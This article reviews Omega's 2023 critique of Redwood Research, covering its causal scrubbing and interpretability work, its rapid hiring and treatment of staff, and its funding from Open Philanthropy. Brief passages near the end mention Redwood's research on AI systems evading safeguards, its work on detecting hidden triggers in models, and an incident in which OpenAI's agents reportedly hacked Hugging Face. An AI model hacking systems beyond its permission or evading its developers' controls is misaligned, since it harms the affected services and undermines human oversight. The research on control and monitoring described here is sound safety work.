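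Thomas did not discuss publishing in his reply, so Redwood's reasons are known mainly from Omega's account. Omega believed Redwood did much of its research to guide its own next steps and did not think the results were worth the effort of writing a paper. Some senior Redwood staff worried that other safety organizations' papers made false claims, and may have wanted to avoid adding weak papers of their own. Redwood also hoped to influence AI companies through personal contacts, particularly at its shared office. Omega answered that Redwood could publish weaker results with clear statements of their limits, and that personal contacts are unreliable because even a company's senior staff cannot always change its course.

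Omega and Nanda disagreed only partly about the time publishing takes. Omega estimated that writing up takes 10 to 20% of a project's time. Nanda thought that seriously aiming for an academic publication takes more. He favoured making write-ups clear, but said that getting them past reviewers can mean changing a project's story, and at worst the choice of project, to suit what reviewers like. He was not convinced that getting his own grokking paper into a conference had been a good use of time. He also thought that Distill, an online journal whose articles he considered better than most conference papers, had basically failed to influence academics.

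Omega replied that the pointless parts of the process, such as reformatting or running an experiment only to satisfy a reviewer, take no more than 5% of a project's time, while the rest often makes the work considerably clearer and more rigorous. As an example, it cited Nanda's grokking paper, which was much more detailed than his earlier blog post. Both sides were generalizing from their own experience. But Nanda agreed that preprints take little effort and are worth posting, so the two largely agreed on the most modest version of Omega's advice, which was to post a preprint of causal scrubbing.

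Some of Omega's reviewers had seen parts of Redwood's unpublished research and thought it generally worse than the published work, so Omega concluded that it was not greatly underestimating Redwood by leaving it out. Omega acknowledged that there might be important work it did not know about, and some Redwood staff had told it that the organization had important insights it had not made public. Readers could not check either impression. Redwood was partly responsible for this uncertainty, but it also means that Omega's verdict on Redwood's total output rested on material that only a few people had seen.

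### What later researchers did with the two works

Omega's worry that academics would overlook causal scrubbing proved largely wrong. The field review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes the method as one of two popular ways to check whether a proposed mechanism causes a model's behaviour. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) lists it among the tools for validating explanations, alongside path patching from *Interpretability in the Wild*. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains the procedure in detail for statisticians working on biology and medicine.

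The other popular method in the 2026 review comes from academic research that Atticus Geiger and colleagues began in 2020. It also tests an explanation by swapping activations between inputs. Soon after Redwood released causal scrubbing, a forum commenter complained that the safety community had not engaged deeply with this research and might be repeating it. The methods differ in their details, but their similarity supports Omega's advice better than the fear of being ignored does. Redwood could have learned earlier how much of its idea already existed through closer contact with academics.

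Researchers have cited causal scrubbing more readily than they have met its standard. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with few connections to make their workings easier to follow. The paper draws heavily on causal scrubbing, but its circuits do not fully pass the test. Among other things, causal scrubbing requires a circuit to keep working when the activations outside it are replaced with activations from other, randomly chosen text. The researchers found this requirement alone much harder to satisfy than the older test of replacing those activations with averages, so they used averages. They hope future work will meet the full standard.

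In his review of causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it is fairly annoying to implement. He also thought researchers had little incentive to use it, because it makes explanations look bad, which he believes they are, and that researchers in the field don't care enough about whether their explanations are accurate. Another researcher replied that the method had been used more than this suggests, mostly on very small models. He had tested explanations of the kind of clock-like addition in Nanda's grokking paper, and they held up well. One developer of ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, said that causal scrubbing had inspired it.

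Shlegeris reported that causal scrubbing, Redwood's own method, gave "mediocre results" for the explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild* of how GPT-2 small picks a name. Together with the good result for clock-like addition, this gives some support to Omega's view that the paper was no better than Nanda's. But Wang and colleagues had a harder problem, because they had to find one mechanism inside a model trained on ordinary text, while Nanda's network did only arithmetic.

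Researchers still use the paper mainly as a worked example. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses its sentences to study why a model gets some cases wrong, partly because the answer is a single word and new findings can be compared with the known circuit. The circuit may now be too familiar to fairly test whether AI systems can discover it, since a system could recall the answer instead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit's main classes of heads from memory, although it credited the research to Anthropic.

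Later work has also cast doubt on the tests behind the circuit. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites evidence that scores of this kind depend heavily on which altered inputs researchers use and how they measure performance. Wang and colleagues' headline figure, that their circuit keeps 87% of the model's lead, therefore depends partly on their decision to take averages from sentences with three unrelated names. They had good reason to do so, since averages over the original sentences would still have contained the information that one name appears twice.

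The paper on latent knowledge, one of the two that Omega used for comparison, had a more basic problem. Later in 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that its method can pick up whatever feature stands out most in the text, which may not be what the model knows. Omega's comparison would look less favourable to the cheaper projects today.

Some of Redwood's influence came through people who had worked on its research. Arthur Conmy, who worked on the name circuit, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who worked on causal scrubbing, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with Sharkey, Chughtai and others. By then they were at Google DeepMind, FAR AI and Apollo Research, respectively.

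### Redwood's own verdict

Redwood's leaders eventually judged this period more harshly than Omega had. "I think what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically," Shlegeris said in his podcast with Greenblatt. The two recalled losing confidence in the field around December 2022, after they applied causal scrubbing to explanations published over the years and got unimpressive scores. They then looked for safety problems that only a detailed understanding of a model's internals could solve, but usually found an easier approach.

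He thought Redwood had chosen the field partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the most useful skill. If Redwood was going to study models' internals at all, he would have preferred many small experiments on basic questions. Greenblatt blamed poor judgement about how to run research, such as when to give up on an idea. Even after the change of direction, Redwood spent time on complicated ways to detect hidden triggers in models, some inspired by causal scrubbing, before finding that simple methods worked better.

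Shlegeris nevertheless called causal scrubbing "a solid intellectual contribution" in his review. He valued it mainly because its negative results persuaded Redwood to stop, and he thought it had little effect on other people's research. Causal scrubbing may well have been Redwood's most important interpretability project, as Thomas's high ranking suggests, but mainly because it showed Redwood that the approach was not working.

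Nanda later reached a similar conclusion. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team moved from reverse-engineering models to research that it can test on practical tasks. Shlegeris had likewise recommended in his review that researchers who use a model's internals measure whether this helps with a useful task and worry less about whether their explanation is faithful. Unlike Redwood's leaders, Nanda continued to work on interpretability in this narrower form.

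The podcast also describes some of the work Redwood had left unpublished. Greenblatt had spent months studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He said most researchers pick behaviours that are easy to explain. Wang and colleagues, for instance, chose their task partly because a simple procedure solves it. Greenblatt instead chose a distinction that accounts for a relatively large share of a model's prediction errors. He split the models' calculations into the direct effects of individual words, the effects of pairs, and those of larger combinations, and read a lot of text to work out what each part did. He found many small rules and corrections to them, which he could not reduce to anything simpler than another trained model.

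Greenblatt now thinks he did many things badly and spent too long on software, which fits the low opinion Omega's reviewers had of Redwood's unpublished research. But his finding was relevant to anyone deciding whether to enter the field, and Omega had argued that other groups could use this kind of result to set their priorities. Greenblatt said the existing papers had led Redwood to think researchers understood these models better than they did. By keeping his results private, Redwood left other readers of those papers with the same mistaken impression.

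## Redwood's staffing, growth and treatment of employees

Omega attributed many of Redwood's research problems to how it hired and managed people. It said Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, grew before it had settled on a research plan, and treated its staff harshly. Nate Thomas, the chief executive, accepted most of the criticism about growth and some about the treatment of staff, but did not respond to the point about seniority.

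Readers could check a few of the claims, but most of the complaints about management came from Omega's conversations with current and former staff and with people who had spent time at Constellation, the shared office Redwood ran. Omega did not name these people and left out some details to protect them.

| Claim | People Omega cited | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff fell from 15 to 10, and around ten people left | No source given | Shlegeris later described a similar rise and fall |
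| Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior people for one programme | No source given | Redwood's announcement gave this as the planned intake |
| Work trials lasted up to four months | "Several" people on trial felt stressed | None |
| Redwood dismissed people after a personal setback | "Multiple cases" | One anonymous former employee |
| Work culture and lack of diversity put people off Redwood | At least 4 | None |
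| People felt pressure to conform at Constellation | 10 or more, including 5 members | None |
| People felt that others saw them as potential dates | 5 to 10, including 2 or 3 members | None, and one woman reported the opposite |

The complaints do not appear to have been isolated, but these numbers are not enough to estimate how common the problems were. According to Open Philanthropy, professionals from roughly 20 organizations used Constellation, and Omega did not say how many people it had asked. Many of those who complained were not members, so they may have known the office mainly as visitors.

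### Hiring ahead of a plan

Redwood had six or seven staff when it began its first project in mid-2021. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in their podcast that it planned to double its technical staff every six months. It did so once, by January 2022, and nearly did so again over the next six months, reaching about 20 people including interns. Shlegeris now calls the plan "ambitious and foolish". Money for AI safety was plentiful at the time, talented people were taking an interest, and FTX was close to its peak. Redwood also expected to become better than other groups at managing a lot of safety research at once.

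Redwood had predicted two of the problems that Omega criticized it for about a year and a half later. When its leaders answered questions on the EA Forum in October 2021, they listed the difficulty of keeping the organization functional as it grew among their likely bottlenecks. They also expected trouble finding people who could lead machine learning projects.

By March 2023 Redwood had shrunk again. Omega described several rounds of layoffs and other departures, and said that two changes of research direction had each led Redwood to let several people go. Two of the causal scrubbing report's authors had also left. Shlegeris said that many of the 20 had only ever been temporary, and that others left as Redwood lost faith in their projects, usually because both he and they wanted it to some degree. He would tell people how they might make the job work, but also that he was not very optimistic.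 Greenblatt compared this to a performance improvement plan, a formal last chance for struggling employees. The two accounts are compatible, since someone who leaves after that conversation could reasonably say either that they resigned or that they lost the job.

Redwood also trained people outside its permanent staff through the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks in January 2022. According to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, they spent the last week training transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They could stay a fourth week for a project of their own. Shlegeris modelled the bootcamp on a web programming course he had taken at 19, where he could work for hours without getting stuck because somebody nearby could always help. He thinks perhaps a majority of the participants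 now work on AI safety, but accepts that many would have done so anyway.

Even Redwood's critics liked MLAB. Omega cited its good reviews, and Neel Nanda, who attended a later round, was very impressed with the teaching but wondered whether running it distracted Redwood from research. A commenter who worked at ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called MLAB the best learning experience she had ever had, by a fairly wide margin. Redwood's programmes and applicant pool had become her group's largest source of recruits, supplying three employees and two people on work trials. She said she was socially very close to Redwood, but the hires are a concrete benefit that Omega's assessment of Redwood's research output leaves out.

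REMIX, the programme for 30 to 50 junior people, is harder to defend. In the winter of 2022 to 2023, Redwood's staff directed projects in which participants used causal scrubbing to explain the behaviour of language models. Omega heard that many of the projects had too little supervision and failed in ways that an experienced mentor would have prevented. It also understood that Redwood planned to drop this line of research within six months, and asked whether the programme could have been worthwhile even on optimistic assumptions.

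Shlegeris and Greenblatt's recollections support this criticism. When advertising REMIX, Redwood had called mechanistic interpretability a particularly promising way to reduce the danger from advanced AI. But the two lost confidence in the field that same winter, and Greenblatt said they were already much more pessimistic before the programme began. Shlegeris remembers walking around his empty lecture room during a week's break in the middle of the programme and wondering whether the research made sense at all. Redwood had scaled up research that its leaders already doubted, though the participants may still have learned useful skills.

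Omega estimated that Redwood had spent 25 to 30% of its money on expanding projects before it had a research agenda it was confident in. Omega conceded that this was easier to justify before FTX collapsed, when many people in effective altruism believed they had more money than good ways to spend it.

### The complaints about working conditions

Omega's most serious complaint was that Redwood had dismissed people, some with little warning, after setbacks such as a personal problem or a conflict at work had made them temporarily less productive. Redwood had sometimes offered unpaid leave, but Omega thought it did so inconsistently. Omega was also alarmed that burnout was common enough for unpaid leave to be one of an employee's better options.

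Omega accepted that management was only partly to blame, because Redwood recruited people who believed that extremely dangerous AI might arrive soon, and such people may overwork without being told to. But Omega argued that even if it did arrive soon, the field would need its researchers for years, so it made no sense to exhaust them in less than a year. It said that some of Redwood's leaders did not see rapid turnover and burnout as significant problems. Redwood privately disputed Omega's broader claim that its leaders gave work culture and diversity a low priority.

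A former employee commented that they had joined expecting an awesome experience but had an awful one, mainly for the reasons Omega gave. They had not known that others had been through the same thing, and found some comfort in learning it. This account was also anonymous, and a forum moderator added a standard notice advising readers to wait for corroboration. It is still more useful than another secondhand report because the writer described their own experience and responded to the passage about dismissals.

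Another commenter learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their short-term contract early. They asked several staff members whether this was true and got no reply. They considered the episode uncharacteristic and remained optimistic about Redwood. After talking to Shlegeris, they added that it seemed to have been a communication problem. The episode looks like careless administration at an organization that had grown too fast, and is only weak evidence of deliberate harshness.

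The complaints about Constellation were vaguer. Omega first wrote that people felt social pressure there to defer or act a certain way. Larks, a forum commenter, pointed out that every workplace has such pressure, such as the expectation that people wipe down the exercise machines. Omega replied that people felt they had to fit in with what they thought funders and senior figures wanted, for example in conversations over lunch. It added this to the post and admitted that the complaint was still hard to evaluate. The clarification makes the complaint more plausible, since some of the people at lunch worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field.

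Some people also told Omega that others treated them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both inside and outside Constellation. Omega said it was hard to assign responsibility for this because work and social life overlapped so much in the Bay Area, and noted that the whole field was mostly male. The commenter from ARC Evals said that she felt very comfortable at Constellation as a woman, and had never felt that she needed to defer or that people valued her for her dating potential. She recognized that her experience did not rule out the complaints, since she was happy to hold her ground and sometimes did not notice things that bothered others.

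Bill, who helped run Constellation, replied that he cared a lot about making it welcoming and invited people to email him. Constellation already had an anonymous form for members, and Nanda suggested one for outsiders, since people with complaints might not want to sign them.

Akash, a commenter who had talked to several people with experience of Redwood, thought its managers probably knew about most of these problems already and had many others to deal with. He wanted Omega to propose specific remedies, and it had proposed a few, including a standard length for work trials and better channels for complaints. Before publishing, Omega had also heard that Redwood was changing who managed the research team and would now give people feedback or two months' notice before letting them go. If so, Redwood's leaders had probably already accepted that the old practice was wrong.

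### Thomas's reply

Thomas adapted his comment from notes he had made over the previous few months. He wrote that he shared many of Omega's concerns and that Redwood should not be satisfied with its rate of research output. He attributed the low rate in substantial part to the wrong organizational structure and weak management practices.

He considered growing too quickly Redwood's most important error so far. It had strained inexperienced managers, led to other mistakes and contributed to some employees having "an unexpectedly bad experience", which he felt bad about. The underlying problem was that Redwood had not been clear about what kind of research it wanted to produce. He now thought it should have settled this, and tested that it could reliably do such research, before hiring more people.

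Thomas also called it an unforced error. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had raised concerns with him several times, and Karnofsky sat on Redwood's board. Thomas had worried that waiting for an unrealistic degree of clarity would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute. "I now think that I was wrong about this," he wrote.

His stated disagreements with Omega were about research, namely the literature review for adversarial training and the importance of causal scrubbing. He was moderately optimistic about Redwood, which he thought was in a substantially better place than six months earlier. He expected each person to get better management now that Redwood had fewer staff. In a later comment he said that most of the value he expected from Redwood came from scenarios where it produced more research per dollar than it had so far.

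One reader who knew little about Redwood called the reply impressively humble. Others noticed what was missing. A commenter was surprised that Thomas, who had seen the critique before publication, had not addressed the shortage of senior researchers, the lack of contact with the wider machine learning field or the conflicts of interest with funders. Another asked him three direct questions:

- Had Redwood ever dismissed someone who had become less productive because of a personal event?
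- Did its leave policy cover such events?
- Did it warn people before dismissing them and give them a chance to improve?

Thomas did not answer these questions in the thread. He may have had good reason, since discussing individual dismissals could have exposed former employees, but he could have described Redwood's leave policy without identifying anyone. His admission confirms that some people had a bad time at Redwood and that its management was partly responsible, but not the most damaging allegation, that Redwood dismissed people because of personal setbacks.

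### Whether Redwood needed more senior researchers

Omega based its claim that Redwood lacked experienced machine learning researchers mainly on people's careers. Redwood's most experienced machine learning researcher had worked at OpenAI for four years, which Omega considered comparable to having just finished a doctorate. Shlegeris had three years of software engineering experience by Omega's count, and had spent two years at MIRI, whose research had little in common with modern machine learning. Thomas had a doctorate in physics and had published some machine learning papers while earning it. Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were much more experienced but only advised Redwood part-time. Redwood had also let some of its more experienced researchers go. Omega struggled to think of a research organization that had achieved much without experienced machine learning researchers among its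 leaders.

One commenter thought that telling Redwood to hire more senior researchers was not much help, because they were one of the scarcest resources in AI safety. The commenter also argued that the dismissals did not show a bias against experience, since an employer learns a great deal about people by working with them. Daniel Filan, another commenter, replied that the criticism could still help people who were deciding whether to work for Redwood or fund it.

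Omega estimated that one senior researcher would cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year, a small sum relative to Redwood's budget, so money was probably not the obstacle. Omega had also written that Redwood's leaders did not seem to be trying to fill the gap. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, however, Redwood had talked seriously with Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah about joining, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. These talks suggest that Redwood's leaders had tried, at least for a while, and that senior researchers were scarce, as the commenter had said.

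Omega's use of the doctorate as a standard was also questionable. It pointed out that many research posts at DeepMind and Google Brain required one, but conceded that plenty of people at OpenAI and Anthropic had no machine learning doctorate. Nanda said he would respect the skills of someone with four years at a leading AI company notably more than those of a new PhD graduate. He thought a standard machine learning background could even teach bad habits for interpretability work. Another commenter, who had interviewed many candidates for engineering jobs, completely agreed that a doctorate was only a rough proxy. The commenter said new graduates could search the literature well, but some had only ever written hurried code that they threw away after the paper came out.

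Nanda thought Redwood should give more weight to machine learning experience when hiring, particularly for adversarial training. This is a better version of Omega's criticism because it concerns people's experience rather than their degrees.

Steinhardt, who gave the most informed assessment of Shlegeris, judged him a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning PhDs and comparable to a research scientist at a top machine learning university. He thought Shlegeris was weaker than the typical PhD at running experiments but very strong conceptually. Some of Omega's contributors revised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading this.

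Steinhardt's comment also partly supports Omega. He thought that Shlegeris would do best alongside a good experimental researcher, or once he had more experience, which he was gaining quickly. Such a colleague might have caught most of the mistakes that Shlegeris and Greenblatt now admit to, such as making the first project too long and persisting with methods that were not working. But Karnofsky and Cotra had already told Redwood that it was growing too fast, and Thomas had not listened, so Redwood did not need a senior machine learning researcher to point that out.

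### Redwood after 2023

Thomas was chief executive for two years. He is now Redwood's board chair and the chief executive of Constellation, according to the Redwood staff profile *Nate Thomas*. Shlegeris leads Redwood, according to its profile *Buck Shlegeris*, and Greenblatt is chief scientist.

Constellation separated from Redwood during this period. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy still described it as a Redwood project, but later called it an independent research centre in *Constellation General Support*, the description of a subsequent grant. Constellation now belongs to its own non-profit, the Constellation Institute. Redwood's managers no longer have to run an office for the rest of the field, although Thomas's two roles still connect the organizations.

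Redwood kept shrinking through 2023, until it had four full-time staff. Shlegeris and Greenblatt seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies, and told employees who asked that their jobs were not secure at all. At one point the two were the only ones left. By mid-2025 Redwood had grown back to 12 full-time employees, plus interns and fellows.

Since late 2023, Redwood has worked mainly on ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to get around their developers' safeguards. In November 2026 its home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, listed research with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, and advice to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In August 2026, Greenblatt and two METR employees reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A Redwood employee and a METR employee also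 spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. Redwood's list is naturally flattering, but leading AI companies would be unlikely to give this kind of access to a group whose technical judgement they did not trust.

This record counts against the claim that Redwood could not succeed without senior machine learning researchers in charge. Neither of its technical leaders has a doctorate. The highest degree listed for Greenblatt in Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt* is a bachelor's in applied mathematics and computer science. The recovery began when Redwood had at most four staff, so hiring many senior people cannot explain it. On its careers page, Redwood asks technical applicants for experience with machine learning and software engineering and does not mention a doctorate.

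Experience still seems to have mattered. Two or three people finished the first paper of the new programme in about four months, with Greenblatt doing much of the work. The follow-up took 16 or 17 months. Shlegeris and Greenblatt attribute this partly to divided attention and to people joining and leaving the project, and Shlegeris adds that many of them were not very experienced. By then Redwood's leaders had also had two years to learn from their mistakes, so they had some of the practical judgement that Omega had found missing in 2023.

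Shlegeris still thinks hiring Perez or Shah would have made a larger Redwood work "wildly better". Greenblatt is less sure, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now and could have changed Redwood's course only if he had strong opinions about the right things.

Redwood followed Omega's advice more clearly on growth. Shlegeris says the general lesson is to work out what you want to do and be good at before hiring a lot of people. Omega deserves little credit for this, because Thomas had reached much the same conclusion by the time he replied, and Open Philanthropy's staff had urged it on him earlier.

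## Redwood's funding and its ties to Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy funded most of Redwood's growth, though its staff warned Redwood against growing too fast. Omega questioned whether the money had been well spent, and whether a young group with little or no track record would have received so much without close ties to its funder.

### What Redwood received and spent

Omega estimated that, of the roughly $21 million it knew of, about $14 million was for Redwood's own work and $7 million for Constellation. The funders' records support the total. Open Philanthropy lists four grants for 2021, whereas Omega described a single $10 million grant. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy gave a slightly larger sum, meant to last 18 months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022), which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, accounts for the rest.

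| Grant | Funder's figure | Omega's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | $9,420,000 | $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy, August 2022 | $10,700,000 | $10 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022 | $1,274,000 | $1.27 million |
| Total | $21,394,000 | Just over $21 million |

The FTX grant that never arrived would have added $6.6 million.

Redwood's tax returns point to a higher income than Omega knew of. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists donations of $13.9 million in 2021 and just under $12 million in 2022, about $4.5 million more in total. Non-profits like Redwood do not have to name their donors publicly, so it is unclear who gave the additional money.

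The returns also show that by the end of 2022 Redwood had spent $15.1 million and still had net assets of $10.9 million. If a third of the spending went on Constellation, as Omega estimated for the grants, Redwood's own work had cost about $10 million by then. Omega and most of the commenters compared Redwood's research with the money it had received, which made the research look more expensive than it had been so far.

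Redwood spent $12.8 million in 2022. Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists 38 employees that year and about $5.5 million in pay, benefits and payroll taxes. Rent and other premises costs came to $2.1 million, and information technology to $1.4 million. These categories cover the research, the bootcamp and the office together, so they cannot be used to confirm Omega's split. One member of Constellation complained to Omega that Redwood had been slow to shut down unused servers, which ran up bills of more than $10,000. That was careless, but the bills were less than 1% of the year's technology costs.

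### The comparison with CHAI

Omega mainly compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI received about $3 million a year, including $2.2 million from Open Philanthropy. It had the equivalent of 24 full-time researchers, about half of whom worked on topics relevant to extreme risks from AI. Omega estimated Redwood's budget for its own operations at about $6.6 million a year, two-thirds of a yearly $10 million grant. Redwood's research staff had varied between 6 and 15.

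Omega wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times CHAI's funding but had not produced 3.5 times as much. Its own figures give several different ratios:

| Comparison | Redwood | CHAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding, without Constellation | $6.6 million | $3 million | 2.2 |
| Yearly funding, with Constellation | $10 million | $3 million | 3.3 |
| Per researcher, Redwood with 15 | $440,000 | $125,000 | 3.5 |
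| Per researcher, Redwood with 6 | $1.1 million | $125,000 | 8.8 |
| Per researcher, Redwood with 15, half of CHAI's staff | $440,000 | $250,000 | 1.8 |
| Per researcher, Redwood with 6, half of CHAI's staff | $1.1 million | $250,000 | 4.4 |

For the research alone, the ratio of total funding is 2.2. Omega did not show how it got 3.5. Spreading the $21 million over two years would give that figure, but that amount includes the office. The cost per researcher at Redwood's peak also gives 3.5, but Omega was writing about total funding.

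Omega thought Redwood compared better with CHAI by headcount, because Redwood's team was about as large as the part of CHAI that worked on extreme risks. The last two rows adjust for this by dividing CHAI's whole budget by half its researchers. That is fair for a funder who cares only about extreme risks and cannot fund that half separately. For any other funder, CHAI's cost per researcher is still $125,000. The rows with six researchers are an extreme case, because they divide a full year's budget by the smallest team Redwood had in two years.

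Much of the remaining gap comes from pay. Omega wrote that a fairly junior research engineer earned $150,000 to $250,000 at Redwood and $200,000 to $500,000 at a company, while an academic researcher in the area earned $40,000 to $50,000. When a reader doubted the last figure, Omega explained that it was the standard rate for PhD students. PhD students accept low pay partly because they are working towards a degree, which Redwood could not offer. A funder could reasonably prefer the cheaper researchers, but CHAI's lower costs are weak evidence that Redwood wasted money.

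Omega also mentioned Sergey Levine's robotics and machine learning group at Berkeley, which by Omega's count published five papers in 2022 of comparable quality to Redwood's, on a substantially smaller budget. Omega conceded that these papers were less relevant to alignment and that the group was at least as large as Redwood. The group had two postdocs, 22 graduate students and 29 part-time undergraduates.

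### OpenAI, start-ups and the choice of yardstick

Omega first claimed that Redwood's funding was much higher than that of any other non-profit lab Open Philanthropy supported. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. The member of Omega who replied had not known this, and Omega corrected the post. Omega now calls OpenAI an exception and a poor comparison, because it adopted a partly for-profit structure in 2019 and has other large investors. The correction still weakens the claim that Redwood's funding was exceptional, since OpenAI's change in 2019 has little bearing on whether Open Philanthropy had ever given a non-profit lab more money.

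The same commenter noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each received hundreds of millions of dollars. Omega replied that Redwood should be compared with academic and non-profit labs, since the companies had different goals and mostly different investors. But Omega included the companies when it judged the qualifications of Redwood's researchers. To meet Omega's standard, Redwood therefore had to match the companies' credentials with a budget closer to a university's. Both comparisons can be useful, but few organizations could have done well on both.

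Another commenter suggested comparing Redwood with start-ups, whose investors also want them to grow quickly. The commenter said a start-up typically raises about $2 million for its first year or two, then about $10 million for the next year or two. Even the payments company Stripe began with $2 million. The commenter calculated that if Redwood's $21 million had to last less than four years, Redwood was spending more than a typical start-up's $5 million a year.

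Redwood's funding covered a shorter period, since Open Philanthropy's second grant ran to about early 2024, roughly two and a half years after Redwood began its first project. The funding averaged about $8.6 million a year over that period. Without Constellation, the average was $5.7 million, close to the start-up figure. The difference was larger in the first year, when Open Philanthropy gave Redwood more than four times a typical first round. Another reader objected that Stripe's early rounds were a decade old and that investors had been unusually generous in 2021. The first commenter agreed, but added that start-ups' valuations might have risen more than the amounts they raised.

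A commenter who works on health care in rural Uganda thought it was almost always a mistake for a non-profit to get this much money so early, however good its founders' reputation. The commenter's organization had employed 43 people and treated 50,000 patients in a year for $104,000. Costs in Uganda are a poor guide to what AI researchers in Berkeley should cost, but the warning about early money fits Redwood's history of growing too fast.

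### Whether the money could have bought more research elsewhere

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on the critique, thought Omega's argument was missing a step. Omega had shown that cheaper researchers produced papers as good as Redwood's best, but not that $20 million could have bought more good research. Two PhD students may write an excellent paper for very little money, but a funder cannot necessarily find 50 more pairs like them. Thomas added that $20 million was the wrong figure, since about a third was for Constellation, and Omega told readers to use $14 million.

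Omega answered Sempere by separating how well Redwood had spent its money from whether Open Philanthropy should have provided it. On the first point, Omega estimated that Redwood could have produced at least as much research of the same quality for $4 million to $8 million over two years. Its main reasons were that a senior researcher could have prevented some of Redwood's mistakes and that 25 to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone to expanding projects too early.

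These reasons explain only part of the difference between $14 million and Omega's estimate. Cutting $14 million by 25 to 30% leaves about $10 million, and a senior researcher would have added around $500,000 over two years. The rest of the saving would have to come from avoided mistakes, for which Omega gave no dollar figure. The estimate is more plausible if the starting point is the roughly $10 million that Redwood had spent on its own work by the end of 2022. The same calculation then gives $7.5 million to $8 million, at the top of Omega's range.

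On the second point, Omega said that several other groups could have used much more money, including two non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, and the academic groups of David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. These organizations received much smaller grants than Redwood. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety about $5 million, to last more than a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $524,000 for FAR and $168,000 for a collaboration with CHAI in the second half of 2022. Steinhardt's lab had a grant of $1.1 million over three years and the equivalent of ten full-time researchers.

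Neel Nanda had said that he could not see how else to spend $20 million and get more good interpretability research. One member of Omega offered him three ideas:

- Fund the academics whom Nanda himself considered good. Open Philanthropy supported one of the three he had named, but not the other two, as far as Omega knew.
- Hire experienced interpretability researchers away from less important problems.
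- Give about 20 early-career researchers $100,000 each for a year, with a short monthly call for advice, and then expand the projects that went well.

The last idea would have cost about $2 million. The writer said that funders had barely tried such approaches, but did not claim that any of the three would definitely have done better than Redwood. Open Philanthropy could have started with many small grants and increased the ones that worked. Instead, it gave Redwood a large sum before seeing any results.

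Nanda thought these were decent ideas, but denied that they were the real alternative to funding Redwood. He argued that Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend but lacked the staff time to find and assess good grants, so it would not have given much more to the other groups if it had not funded Redwood. Professors often did not know how to apply, he said, some did not want money from effective altruists, and many would struggle to spend more than $1 million productively. An interpretability professor might also use the grant to make AI more capable. Nanda had once recommended such a grant, and assessing it took him a lot of time.

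He also doubted there were many experienced researchers to hire away. He had met one person who roughly fitted the description, and had helped them get a grant from FTX at the start of November 2022, days before the company collapsed.

Steinhardt replied that Redwood had also taken up grantmakers' time. He guessed that Open Philanthropy had spent far more time on Redwood than on most grantees, given that it had a seat on Redwood's board. Even if time was the scarce resource, he thought it was fair to ask which other grants the same hours could have produced. Steinhardt was glad that Redwood existed and thought its research was promising. He mostly objected that Open Philanthropy had undervalued other groups, including some academics who seemed to him obvious choices, and he attributed this to a bias against academia. He had competing interests, since he ran an academic lab with Open Philanthropy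 funding and had also advised Redwood.

An Open Philanthropy employee who had recently taken over much of its technical AI safety grantmaking then explained that Steinhardt had sent a list of academics in November and December 2022. The employee was then working full-time on applications from organizations that had lost FTX money. This work tailed off in January, but larger grants and writing projects followed. The employee said they had not decided against anyone on the list, should in hindsight have contacted a few of them by about February, and planned to talk to several in the next quarter.

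This supports Nanda's view that time was scarcer than money, at least that winter. It also supports Steinhardt's, because good candidates waited for months while nobody assessed them. But it does not explain Open Philanthropy's earlier choices, because the first two rounds of grants to Redwood came in 2021 and August 2022, before FTX collapsed.

Nanda's argument is a good defence of Redwood, which was not responsible for finding better uses of its funder's money, but a weaker one of Open Philanthropy. A smaller first grant would have taken little extra staff time, and Open Philanthropy could have kept the money saved until somebody had time to look for other grantees. A smaller grant might also have slowed the hiring that Thomas later regretted. Omega recommended smaller first grants for all young organizations whose only track record is their founders' reputation.

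### The alleged conflicts of interest

Omega listed four kinds of tie between Redwood and Open Philanthropy:

- Two of Redwood's leaders had a current or past relationship with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker.
- A member of Redwood's board was married to a different grantmaker.
- One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's board.
- Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

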